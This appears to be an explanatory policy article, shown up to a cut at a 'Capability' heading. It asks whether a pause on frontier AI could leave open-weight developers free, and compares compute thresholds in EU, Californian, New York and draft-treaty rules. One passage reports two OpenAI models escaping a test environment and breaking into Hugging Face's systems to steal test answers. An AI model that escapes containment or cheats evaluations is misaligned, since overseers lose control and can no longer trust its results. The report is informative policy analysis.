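# Can frontier AI development be paused while open-source AI continues to flourish?

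## What a frontier-only pause is and what it promises open developers

A frontier-only pause is a rule, or an agreement among companies or states, under which developers would stop training AI models above a stated level of capability while everyone working below that level carried on as before. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached, and a frontier model is one at or near it. A handful of companies train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Universities, start-ups, hobbyists, and firms that publish their models for anyone to download make up a far larger group working below the frontier. Advocates of a pause usually promise that it would not restrict this group. Whether that promise can hold depends partly on how developers make models and partly on what the advocates have asked for.

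### How developers make and use a model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train one in two stages. In pretraining, they split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch so that the network predicts the next token a little better. Post-training is any further training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that works through long tasks by itself. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

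Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total for pretraining at

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens: about two operations per parameter to compute each prediction, and four more to work out how to correct the weights. (Where a model activates only part of its network for each token, N counts the active part.) A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference needs only the first two operations, so this model would use about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and it would have to process some 30 trillion tokens for its users before inference had consumed as much compute as pretraining did. The same chips can do both jobs. A full data centre is therefore no proof that its owner is training anything.

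Developers can also gain capability more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model picks up part of the stronger model's ability without its developer paying for the research and computation behind it. The practice is common but contested. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison says he was surprised to find it defended in a July letter in favour of open weights, which 235 companies signed.

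### Closed, open-weight and open-source

A trained model's weights are a file, and the developer decides who gets it. Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude Fable 5 on its own servers and sells access, so the model is closed. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model because its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets anyone download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further. Strictly, an open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study the model and rebuild it. The Olmo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, meet that standard, since the institute publishes the training data and code along with the weights. Few developers release this much, and many people say "open source" when they mean open-weight.

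For a pause, the practical difference is that a developer can still suspend a closed model after release. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with US export controls, then restored access. No developer could do the same with an open-weight model, because other people have their own copies.

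Smaller labs, which lack the compute and revenue of the leading companies, rely largely on such copies. Many download a large model and adapt it, and never pretrain one themselves.

### A pause and pacing

Under a pause, developers train nothing above the stated level until a set date or until some condition is met. Pacing lets training continue but slows the arrival of more capable models. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, proposed a rule that could do either. It would require frontier companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to inference for outside customers. If the government sets the share at 100%, no compute remains for training, which amounts to a pause. If it sets the share at 70% and reserves another 25% for safety research that the companies must publish, about 5% is left for making models more capable. Even the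 100% setting would allow a little progress, since companies could stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers would keep making inference cheaper. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* calls both settings "pacing the frontier" and treats the pause as a stopgap, so a proposal labelled "pacing" may include a pause.

A pause fixes the permitted level, so open developers who trail the frontier will eventually reach it. They may never reach it under pacing, which lets the level rise.

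### The promise

The best-known version of the promise dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training models beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Critics saw this as an attack on AI research in general. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that the letter did not seek a ban on all research and development or on systems already on the market, and that it addressed "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability". The FAQs cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA and agreed on conditions for the rest.

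The institute wrote of models "larger than GPT-4" but never defined exactly which models a pause would cover. In response to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, it said that training compute was a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. Size, power and compute are different quantities, but in the spring of 2023 a limit based on any of them would probably have affected the same few companies. The institute also argued that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. Much of the reassurance depended on the pause being short, so it weakens as a pause grows longer.

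PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group, makes the same promise about a pause with no fixed end. It wants a ban, preferably under an international treaty, on more powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to build provably safe ones and the public has democratic control over them. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, almost all existing AI would stay legal, and "most future AI models will remain legal, too".

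Neither organisation mentions open-weight models or small labs in these texts. The assurance covers such developers only by implication, assuming that they are below the line, as many are. But "frontier" describes what a model can do and "open" describes how its developer releases it, so a model can be both. The promise protects a company that publishes weights close to the frontier, but one more successful training run could put that company among those the pause would stop.

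### The calls of 2026

The 2023 letter set its limit at a particular model, but the demand in 2025 covered a kind of system that nobody had yet built. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

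In June 2026 Anthropic urged the major labs to consider a coordinated pause, according to *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. That same month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much its models were already contributing to building their successors. The end point of that trend is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point and did not consider it inevitable, but *When AI builds itself* warned that it could arrive before most institutions were ready.

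In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open-weight AI, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The incident alarmed people inside and outside the labs. OpenAI had already disclosed it when employees of the leading companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. The signatories argued that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", they argued, but competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone, and the means for a joint slowdown do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to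 build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Their individual views differ. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects comments from signatories, including an OpenAI employee who is against stopping and a colleague, Micah Carroll, who thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, early signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up about 4% of those companies' combined staff, with close to 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Although that share is small, the list includes senior leaders such as Anthropic's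 chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The statement's wording doesn't make clear what it would mean for open developers. It concerns automated AI development, which could in principle happen wherever someone has a capable enough model and enough chips. In endorsing the statement, OpenAI said it hoped to develop the tools with other labs and "the open-source community". Open developers thus have a role in helping to develop the tools, but neither the statement nor the two companies' endorsements say whether the tools would apply to open developers.

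On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter and called for an actual slowdown. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was now speeding up the development of AI, and that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The 2023 call had made little sense to him because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, so the extra months would have been wasted. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)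 reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with the essay, while President Trump dismissed it.

Amodei addressed his plan to frontier companies, but he also backed measures against the unauthorised distillation of frontier models, to keep China from overtaking the United States if it slows down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those measures could affect developers who train models on a closed model's outputs, even if they never approach the frontier.

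On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an actual pause. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and halt development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On 30 November, without naming the bill, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he wrote, it would stop. He instead outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit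 on recursive self-improvement, which could be a waiting period, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as he announced in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar replied the same night that AI too powerful for humans to control had to be banned.

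By the end of 2026, the companies were asking for pacing, while campaigners and some legislators were asking for a pause. Both camps gave everyone else much the same assurance, but neither had specified how it would apply to open models.

### What it would mean to flourish

A hypothetical ten-person lab might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on court records and publish the result. Under a pause, the lab could flourish in one sense and decline in another.

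Open developers might want only the freedom to build and publish. A pause that applies only above a high threshold leaves that freedom intact, and this is what pause advocates usually promise.

The lab also needs chips it can afford to rent and a strong base model to start from, and the law only partly determines whether it can get them. Suppose the company that published the base model finds that its next version would cross the line, so it trains and releases nothing. The ten people would go on working with an ageing model, even though no regulator had restricted them directly. A pause could also make compute cheaper, because frontier companies that may not train might rent out their spare chips.

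Or the lab and the wider open community may care most about staying close to the frontier. This is usually measured by the lag between a closed model reaching some capability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag were eight months when a pause began, and open developers kept up their speed, they would catch up eight months later. The pause would look like a success for them until they reached the same limit and had to stop too. But they might slow down before then. The AI Futures Project expects slower American companies to slow Chinese ones too, by leaving them weaker models to distil from and less to steal. Open-weight developers who rely on distillation would presumably slow down for the same reason.

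### The six premises

The argument for pausing frontier AI while leaving open-source AI alone needs six premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Lawmakers can write a rule that picks out frontier development. It has to catch the few training efforts that worry pause advocates and miss the thousands that do not, in terms that a developer can check before starting a run.

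2. The line keeps its meaning over time. Developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, and yesterday's frontier becomes ordinary. A line fixed at GPT-4's level in 2023 would by now forbid a great deal of routine work.

3. Open models can stay outside the rule without defeating the pause. If open-weight developers may go on past the level at which the large companies had to stop, the frontier has only changed hands.

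4. Smaller labs do not suffer through the market. A rule can exempt them on paper and still protect the incumbents' lead, or dry up the supply of new base models.

5. Enforcement does not reach those below the line. Inspectors who look for forbidden training runs have to look somewhere, and chips, cloud accounts and published weights belong to small developers as well as large ones.

6. The parties whose consent a pause needs would accept it in this form. The leading companies would have to stop while others continued. Governments, those of the United States and China above all, would have to trust that no rival could use the exemption for open models to pull ahead.

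## Drawing the line by training compute

The first premise requires a rule that covers a few training efforts, exempts thousands of others, and lets developers know in advance whether it applies to them. Most of the lawmakers and treaty drafters who have tried to write such a rule have used training compute, which a developer can work out before training starts. Whether a compute threshold separates the frontier from everyone else depends on where it is set, and the main thresholds now in law or in draft differ by as much as a factor of 100.

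### Why lawmakers count computation

A pause has to stop a model before anyone trains it, when no one can test the model or confidently predict what it will be able to do. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on compute as an available proxy, although Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by their capabilities. The paper sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence.

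*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also objects that evaluators cannot test for dangers nobody has thought of. Compute is at least an objective quantity, and every frontier developer needs a great deal of it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, so a regulator needs one threshold instead of two.

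Training costs also rise with compute, so a high line spares small developers. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, one H100 needs about 560,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.1 million, one of 10²⁵ about $11 million, and one of 10²⁶ about $110 million. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up or a national research programme can find $1 million, but very few organisations can spend $110 million on a single run.

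Compute is a crude measure of danger. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" and gives examples of models that use 10²⁴ FLOP but do only one thing, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather. A compute rule therefore needs a second condition to exclude such models. California's law covers only models that developers train on broad data and design for general use. The MIRI draft has no such condition, so a small lab with a large weather model would have to apply for an exception, which an international body could authorise for safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

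### Estimating a run before it starts

By the rule of thumb from the previous section, 6 × N × D, pretraining a planned model with 50 billion active parameters (N) on 20 trillion tokens (D) would take

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The word "active" matters because most large open models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Part of such a model is divided into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The others do no arithmetic on that token, so they add nothing to the count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much and well above the European Union's line for the most advanced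 models. The Commission's version of the formula does use total parameters, but it applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's worked examples, training a model took 370,000 H100-hours. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

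Both methods leave room for error. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. That is reasonable when crossing the threshold only triggers a notification, since a developer in doubt can notify anyway. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a careful developer with the same uncertainty would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

A compute threshold also needs a rule for what to count. For the European line at 10²⁵, developers must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten must count the computation behind all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments that taught its staff something, and synthetic data that anyone can download. Many developers train with less precise arithmetic to save time, which could have created another loophole, but the Commission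 counts every operation equally whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues use either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

### The lines in law and in draft

The European Union has two compute thresholds. The lower one comes from the European Commission's guidelines, which treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the requirements for such models as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold but raised it because the models it had found below 10²³ FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think the law should cover.

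The higher European line, at 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". The developer does not need permission to train such a model, but has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the line, which may be before training starts. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can contest the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests.

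California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with large revenues must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, considering among other things whether people can tell before they begin training that the law will apply to them.

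New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from one of these, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state then dropped the cost test and the distillation clause. The cost test had made little difference, since 10²⁶ operations cost about $110 million at $2 per chip-hour. The new definition, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

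The MIRI draft, from November 2025, is the only one of these texts written as a pause for today's models. It bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, which also covers any further training of a model that predates the agreement. Training runs between 10²² FLOP and these limits are monitored. The developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Below 10²² FLOP, developers can train whatever they like without telling anyone. The draft estimates that sixteen H100s would take about a week to use that much compute.

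*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a precursor to the 10²⁴ limit. That draft would also have banned possessing or using models above the limit, so people would have had to give up any they had already downloaded, whereas Scher and colleagues would let people keep them.

| Rule | Line, in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
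| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public reports and incident reports; risk plans from large companies |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California |
| MIRI draft, monitored band | 10²² | Approval and inspection |
| MIRI draft, post-training | 10²³ | Prohibition |
| MIRI draft, any training run | 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
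| Miotti's 2023 draft | 10²¹ | Regulation and proof of safeguards |
| Miotti's 2023 draft | 10²⁴ | Prohibition of development, possession and use |

Some of the thresholds in this table trigger reporting requirements, while others prohibit training. Suppose a company plans a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In Europe, it has to notify the Commission and test its model, but it can go ahead. In California, it has no obligations under SB 53. Under the MIRI draft, it has to cancel the run. Setting a reporting threshold too low makes some developers do unnecessary paperwork, whereas setting a prohibition too low ends projects that were never dangerous, and setting it too high lets dangerous ones proceed.

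The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds are weak evidence that a pause would affect only a handful of companies, because legislators chose them to decide who should file reports. Drafters who had to choose a threshold for a ban set it much lower. Scher and colleagues put theirs slightly below the compute used for near-frontier models in August 2025, because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and they wanted a margin for better training methods. Their agreement is therefore stricter than a pause on frontier models alone.

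### Which open models are above which line

The next table applies the formula to parameter and token counts that developers have published. OpenAI has not published a token count for gpt-oss-120b, so its total is the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The other totals cover only pretraining, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

| Open model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Highest line passed |
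|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
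| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 billion | unknown | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 41 billion | unknown | unknown | unknown |
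| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Every model with a known total used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban at California's threshold of 10²⁶ would have stopped none of these ten, and a ban at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would have stopped only the one from Meta, a large developer. A ban at 10²⁴ would have stopped all ten, including three from developers that are not frontier companies. Arcee is an American start-up, the Allen Institute is a non-profit, and two public universities and a national computing centre built the Swiss model and published it along with its training data.

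Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some existing models would exceed their limit, and they count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Open pretraining could continue under a cap at that level. Olmo 2 32B is so close to the cap that a 30% error in its estimated training compute could put it on either side, and a mixture-of-experts model with 5 billion active parameters could still train on 33 trillion tokens. Open developers could keep making models of roughly that size, but they could not make another Kimi K2, and they would have to accept on-site inspectors.

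Under the MIRI draft, training even very small models would require written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. To justify its lower threshold, the Commission calculated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The totals range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so all eight fall inside the draft's monitored band. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, can run on a phone, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

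The models in the table mostly date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones will often have used more compute. GLM-5 would already be over the EU line if its post-training took about half as much compute as its pretraining. Mistral Large 3 would be over it if it was pretrained on more than 41 trillion tokens. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of open and closed models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher line to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

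The line at 10²⁶ is much further off. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach it, about nine times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. An open developer would more plausibly reach it by training a much larger model or using a great deal of reinforcement learning, and either would probably cost at least tens of millions of dollars.

### Building on someone else's model

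Most small labs never pretrain a large model, so a rule affects them mainly through how it counts the compute someone else used to train the original model. If the rule added that compute to their own, anyone who fine-tuned a model above the line would be above it too, even if the fine-tuning took only an afternoon on rented chips.

The ten-person lab from the previous section might choose Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and fine-tune it on 2 billion tokens of court records. By the same formula, the fine-tuning takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 2,600 times what the lab used, so the lab has no duties as a model provider.

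The one-third rule is stricter when a lab neither knows nor can estimate how much compute was used to train the original model. The Commission then substitutes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for all others. If a base model without systemic risk was trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a lab that knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10²⁴ to modify it, while a lab that can't find out or estimate the figure can use only 3.3 × 10²², about a fiftieth as much. Developers therefore help smaller labs downstream when they publish their training figures.

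Under California's SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned copy of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is itself a frontier model. But the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. On the most natural reading, a small team that adds a little training of its own is not a frontier developer. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the definition refers back to the clause that adds the totals together. New York has copied the wording.

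The MIRI draft counts only the compute used in the new run, not the original total. Its drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but they think governments can still prevent large modifications. The lab's run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP would need no approval, but a run on 5 billion tokens would, because it would exceed 10²² FLOP. The ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP would begin at about 41 billion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and 520 billion for Kimi K2, which uses much less compute per token. That is ample for most fine-tuning, but perhaps not for the heavy reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the V3 base, and Scher and colleagues estimate the training compute at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. Those figures are rounded, but they suggest that turning V3 into R1 took more compute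 than the draft would allow.

Hobbyists and small labs also merge models, usually by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions of the same base, which takes almost no compute. For the European total, developers have to include the compute used to produce all the weights they combine. If the base took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, merging three versions would come to more than 10²⁵ FLOP with the base counted three times, and far less with it counted once. Counting it once seems right, since the pretraining happened only once, but the guidelines don't specify this. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters by a search or learning method. Plain averaging arguably isn't one, in which case anyone could merge existing models freely.

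A developer might also try to stay below a compute line by splitting a run into stages. This doesn't work in Europe or California if one company does all the stages. The European Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of the large pretraining run as work on the same model, and California's SB 53 adds the compute from later training to the total.

Two companies working in sequence can produce a model above a compute threshold that neither crosses alone. Suppose one trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights, and another continues training it with 6 × 10²⁵ more. The total is above California's threshold of 10²⁶, but neither company has used that much compute, so the result may be a frontier model even though neither company is a frontier developer. The European rules would cover both companies, since the first model is already above their threshold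 of 10²⁵ and the second company has added more than a third of the first model's compute. But the European rules have a gap at smaller scales. If the first company stops at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the second adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second added less than a third. The Commission could still close the gap by designating the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative.

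The MIRI draft limits each training run separately, and its article on training has no rule for adding up successive runs. A developer could do a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP, for a total of almost 10²⁴, without having to report any of them. Evading the limits this way would be slow, taking about two years on sixteen H100s, though several small clusters could share the work. The draft leaves much of the detail to annexes, and a rule for cumulative totals would have to be in one of them.

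Distillation is the hardest case for any of these counts because the new model benefits from all the compute used to train the stronger one. The Commission lets the new model's developer leave that compute out of the total. New York's original law would have covered a distilled model if the stronger model was above the line, even if the distilled model's own training took far less compute, as long as that compute cost more than $5 million. Since the amendment, the law covers a distilled model only if its own training takes more than 10²⁶ operations.

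## Drawing the line by company size, capability or open release

A compute threshold misses capable models trained with little computation, such as distilled models, and applies regardless of who trains the model. A rule could instead depend on the developer's size, the model's capabilities, or whether the developer publishes the weights. Legislators usually add these criteria to a compute threshold, either to exempt some developers above it or to cover some below it.

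### Company size

A company knows its revenue before it starts a training run, so a size test is easy to apply. Used alone, it would be too broad, because it would cover any large supermarket chain that fine-tunes a chatbot. California's SB 53 therefore applies a size test only to developers that have already passed 10²⁶ training operations. Those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish a risk plan. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same $500 million figure, and so did a federal discussion draft in June 2026, according to ArcaMax.

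A month later, on 23 July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a narrower federal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its test differs by combining revenue with spending on AI development, both counted over the previous 36 months. The bill starts from the same compute threshold as California's law and then sorts developers into tiers.

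| Tier | Size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | A report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published risk framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an organisation that the government licenses |

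Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion, sells nothing, spends $1.5 billion in two years and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. California would count it as a frontier developer but not a large one. The federal bill would do the same, because a developer has to meet both tests to count as large and this one has no revenue. If the start-up keeps the model to itself and uses it to design a successor, it doesn't have to publish a report, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It would only have to send the government incident reports. The employees who signed the July statement were worried about this kind of automated AI research.

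The example is realistic. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 and had no product on sale.

The federal revenue threshold is at least low. The start-up would pass $50 million over three years by averaging $17 million a year, whereas California would treat it as large only once it earned more than $500 million in a single year. A test based only on spending would have covered the company from the beginning. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 proposal for a federal transparency law, would define frontier developers by their annual spending on AI research and development. The reach of such a test would still depend heavily on the spending threshold, since $1 billion pays for about nine training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the rental price assumed in the previous section.

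These tests do not exempt a large company that publishes its weights. If Meta trained an open-weight model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would have the same duties as a competitor that kept its model closed, except that the security requirement covers only nonpublic weights. The federal bill counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. Releasing weights is also one of the changes that may require a new report under the bill, so a company that first sold access to a model and published the weights later might have to report twice. A model like Llama 3.1 405B, which took less than half of 10²⁶ operations to train, would fall outside both rules no matter how rich its developer was.

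Under the bill, the Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the aim as reaching developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Because the department could not lower the thresholds, small developers could trust that it would not later extend the rules to them. It also could not extend them to the start-up without revenue unless Congress changed the law.

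Gaps like this are tolerable when the size test only decides how much paperwork a company must do, but they would be serious in a pause. Google would have to stop, while a start-up with enough money could train the model Google was not allowed to, and investors would notice that opportunity. The rules on affiliates would stop a large company from using a subsidiary to do this, but probably not from funding a start-up it did not control.

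### The dispute over SB 1047

California had tried a test based on training costs before it settled on revenue. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Many open-model developers opposed the bill, even though very few companies could have met either test in 2024.

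They mainly worried about what others might do with a model after its release. A developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither a covered model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Derivatives included copies that others had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. If a stranger spent $50,000 removing the safeguards from a published model and then used it in an attack, a court might have asked whether the original developer should have foreseen it. Earlier versions of the bill also seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

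Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, and so that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning became responsible for the result. Critics still feared that companies such as Meta would stop publishing large models rather than accept the liability. Small labs would then have lost their base models, even though the bill placed no duties on those labs.

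Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 for a different reason, objecting that it singled out models by cost and scale when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was an argument for regulating more models, and it pointed towards a test based on capability.

SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom signed a year later, kept the compute threshold but dropped the cost test, the shutdown requirement and the duty of care. The remaining duties were to publish and report, which a developer can do whether or not it releases its weights. Open-model developers got most of what they wanted because the law required less of all developers. A pause could not accommodate them this way, because its main requirement is that developers not train the model at all.

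### Capability

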